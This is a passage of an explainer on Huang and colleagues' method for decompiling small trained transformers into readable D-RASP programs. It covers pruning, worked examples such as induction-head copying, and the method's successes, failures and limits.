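The starting figure is somewhat inflated because it assumes a separate feed-forward function for each variable, which is an approximation made as part of the simplification. The exact translation has one feed-forward operation per layer and would have 331,700 lines by Huang and colleagues' line-counting formula.

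### Pruning with gates

To decide what to remove, Huang and colleagues put a trainable gate on each connection between components and add a training penalty for each connection that remains, much as edgewise subnetwork probing does. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that is the same for every input and position, so the connection no longer carries information about the input.

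Writing out millions of lines before pruning would take too much memory, so pruning happens in three stages:

1. **Components.** The gates are on whole connections between heads and feed-forward layers. Closing one removes every program line that depends on it. The same training run learns the constants for layer normalisation.
2. **Variables.** The method splits the surviving connections into separate variables and prunes these. Where possible, it also replaces a feed-forward layer that has several inputs with a sum of newly fitted functions of one input each.
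3. **Selectors.** It splits each remaining head's scores into individual selectors and prunes them. A selector that depends only on the key can take over from one that compares key and query.

A higher penalty gives a shorter but less accurate program. Huang and colleagues try many penalties and choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if the pruned model gives the same answer as the original at every scored position.

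### Replacing matrices with readable rules

After pruning, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices with entries from a small library. An identity matrix becomes the rule "key equals query", and an identity matrix shifted by one becomes "key is one before the query". A similar library for feed-forward functions includes "leave unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry".

In the published programs, the libraries replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. The method makes the other matrices sparser and tries to round them to whole numbers, and a person reads them as heat maps. For the other feed-forward functions, the reader has to infer a rule from sample inputs and outputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (*Decompiling Transformers*) also show the programs on an interactive page, where readers can compare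 shorter and longer versions for the same model.

These replacements usually cause little loss of accuracy. Across all decompilable models, average match accuracy was 93% after the first stage of pruning and 95% at the end. But the method accepts a replacement matrix if accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning, so a program near 90% after pruning can end up below 90%. Accuracy fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program, and from 92% to 80% for one program that finds three interleaved majorities. For both tasks, another extracted program stayed above 90%.

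The library matrices also contain numbers as large as 10,000, which make the softmax almost all-or-nothing. The final program can therefore reproduce the model's answers but not its confidence in them.

### The most frequent letter

The three-line program for finding the most frequent letter is, in condensed form:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))   # letters only
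prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages the tokens with equal weights, which gives the share of each token so far. The second line uses each letter's share as its output score and ignores special tokens. The model answers at the separator, SEP. For the input "abac", the variable `a1` contains:

| | BOS | a | b | c | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| share at SEP | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

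The letter "a" has the highest score, so the program outputs it. Huang and colleagues found essentially this program in a one-layer model and a four-layer model. They also trained ten one-layer models from different random starts. Pruning these models left seven different sets of connections, but after the final simplifications all ten gave the same program.

### Copying a string without repeats

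The model that copies a string of distinct numbers has two layers with one head each. In condensed form, its program is:

```
s1      = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1      = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)           # previous token
s2      = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))   # from SEP, find BOS
a2      = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)           # next output
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))             # constant bias
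prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the input is 7, 2, 9. The table shows the variables as the model writes its copy, leaving out the BOS token at the start.

| Token | 7 | 2 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | BOS | 7 | 2 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 2 |
| Output | | | | 7 | 2 | 9 | EOS |

`a1` holds the token before each position. At SEP, the program finds the position whose previous token was BOS, which is where the string starts, and outputs the 7 there. At the 7 it has just written, it finds an earlier position with 7 in `a1` and outputs the 2 there. At the last 9, the only match is SEP, so no number gets a high score and the constant bias makes the model output EOS, the end-of-sequence token.

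This is an induction head, the mechanism Zhou and colleagues predicted from their RASP-L program for the task. They compared only accuracies, whereas here the same steps were recovered from the trained weights.

The final program solves 100% of the test inputs to two decimal places, but matches the model on only 94%. The model was at least 99.2% accurate in every range of lengths, so a program that is always correct should match it more often. The figures may come from different test samples.

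### Other extracted programs

If numbers can repeat, looking up only the previous token is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a model on strings in which single numbers repeat but no pair of neighbours does. At training step 3,300, its program adds two selectors, one that matches the current token and one that matches the token before it. A position that satisfies both gets the highest score, so the sum works as an "and", for the same reason it could in a Tracr head. Another program for the task uses a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable. Huang and colleagues attribute this program to further training of the same model, which would mean that the algorithm kept changing after performance had stopped improving.

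The sorting program resembles Zhou and colleagues' one-step solution. Its selector gives the highest score to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and a feed-forward layer then keeps only the strongest candidate. The program's match accuracy is 90%, which only just meets the criterion.

A model for brackets nested up to four deep attends equally to all positions to compute the shares of tokens that are opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. There is always exactly one BOS token, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The model allows another opening bracket only if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the BOS share. It allows the string to end only if the opening and closing shares are equal. Models for depths 2 and 12 also solved the task, but used more complicated versions of this method with unequal weights for opening and closing brackets.

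### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task or language, they kept the model that did best on longer inputs. They counted a model as generalising if it solved at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. They measured match accuracy on all lengths up to 150 tokens.

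| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. This fits the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs.

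Some of the successes on formal languages are weak evidence for the method because the programs are so simple. The language of strings made only of 1s needs just a constant bias, and two others need only a table of which letters can follow the current one.

The pattern is also less clean when one looks at more than one model per task. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starts for each of the eight tasks:

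| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| More common of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeats | 7 | 7 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse, no repeats | 8 | 9 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

Whether a model generalised was strongly linked to whether it could be decompiled, but at least three models generalised and could not be decompiled, and at least three others were decompiled even though they did not generalise.

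### Does a failure mean there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues treat failed decompilation as evidence about how a model works. They think models that don't generalise probably rely on entangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. They acknowledge that the method could miss a program that exists, for example if layer normalisation can't be made linear, but they consider this uncommon.

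For some tasks, theory supports their view. They prove that D-RASP programs define the same functions as C-RASP, the counting language, if the programs round their results to a fixed precision, don't use `pos`, and have only logarithms of positive rational numbers (or minus infinity) in their matrices. The softmax turns such scores into rational weights, so checking whether an average exceeds some value amounts to comparing weighted counts, which C-RASP can do. Parity has no C-RASP program, so a failure to extract one is unsurprising.

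The theorem also fits one failure among the models that generalised. C-RASP can't express the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0, yet the trained model solved every test input up to length 150. Huang and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy, because it didn't include especially difficult strings.

The other four languages in this group do have short programs. Changing the 4 in the program above to a 3 gives a program for brackets nested up to three deep. The model for this language was perfect at every tested length, but the method failed on it, although it succeeded for depths 2, 4 and 12.

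The obstacle for this model was layer normalisation, not the length of the translation. The model has one layer and one head, and Huang and colleagues' translation of such a model has just 13 lines before any pruning. Two of the other four generalising language models that failed are the same size and had the same obstacle. D-RASP could in principle express layer normalisation's original division, since an elementwise operation can be any function, but the result would be a vector without labelled dimensions.

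Another reason for caution is that the method failed on a copying model saved shortly before the end of training, although it could decompile the finished model. The saved model already solved 99.2% of inputs with 51 to 100 tokens and 81% of longer ones. A model that copies so well at twice the training length probably has most of the copying mechanism.

The test also favours models that generalise. A program has to match the model on lengths up to 150, so a program for a model that fails beyond length 50 would have to reproduce the model's errors. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on lengths up to 50 but poor on longer inputs, and repeated the first stage of pruning using only those shorter lengths. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was linear.

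When the failed models were pruned with layer normalisation left in place, most still needed many of their connections to reach 90%. This suggests that normalisation is not the only difficulty and that many of these models are more entangled.

### The missing test on known programs

The paper reports no test of the pipeline on models with known programs, such as Tracr's or InterpBench's. It mentions Tracr only as the opposite of decompilation and as the subject of earlier work. Such a test would show how often the method misses a short program when one exists. A researcher could compile programs into models with a causal mask, rotate the residual stream and count how many programs the pipeline recovers.

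Testing on Tracr or InterpBench models would leave out the step that seems to cause the most trouble, because neither kind of model has layer normalisation. A better test would use the method behind InterpBench to train networks with layer normalisation to follow known programs.

A known program would also help check the successes. Pruning starts from the model's own weights, so a match is better evidence than it would be for a guessed program. But the method also learns new constants, refits feed-forward layers and replaces matrices, and each of these steps could produce the right answers in a way the model doesn't. Repeated pruning gave stable results, which is reassuring. For 10 of the 21 models, every pruning run above 90% gave the same program, and for 17 of the 21, every run's connections either contained those of the chosen program or were contained in them.

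### Could this work on language models?

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is too varied and includes grammar and facts about the world. They consider it more plausible, though they have not tested it, that a language model contains small programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Their main reason is that researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and these do the same thing as the extracted copying program.

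The method would also need changes to work on most current language models, because it assumes learned absolute position vectors like GPT-2's and those models encode position in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-2's design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it.
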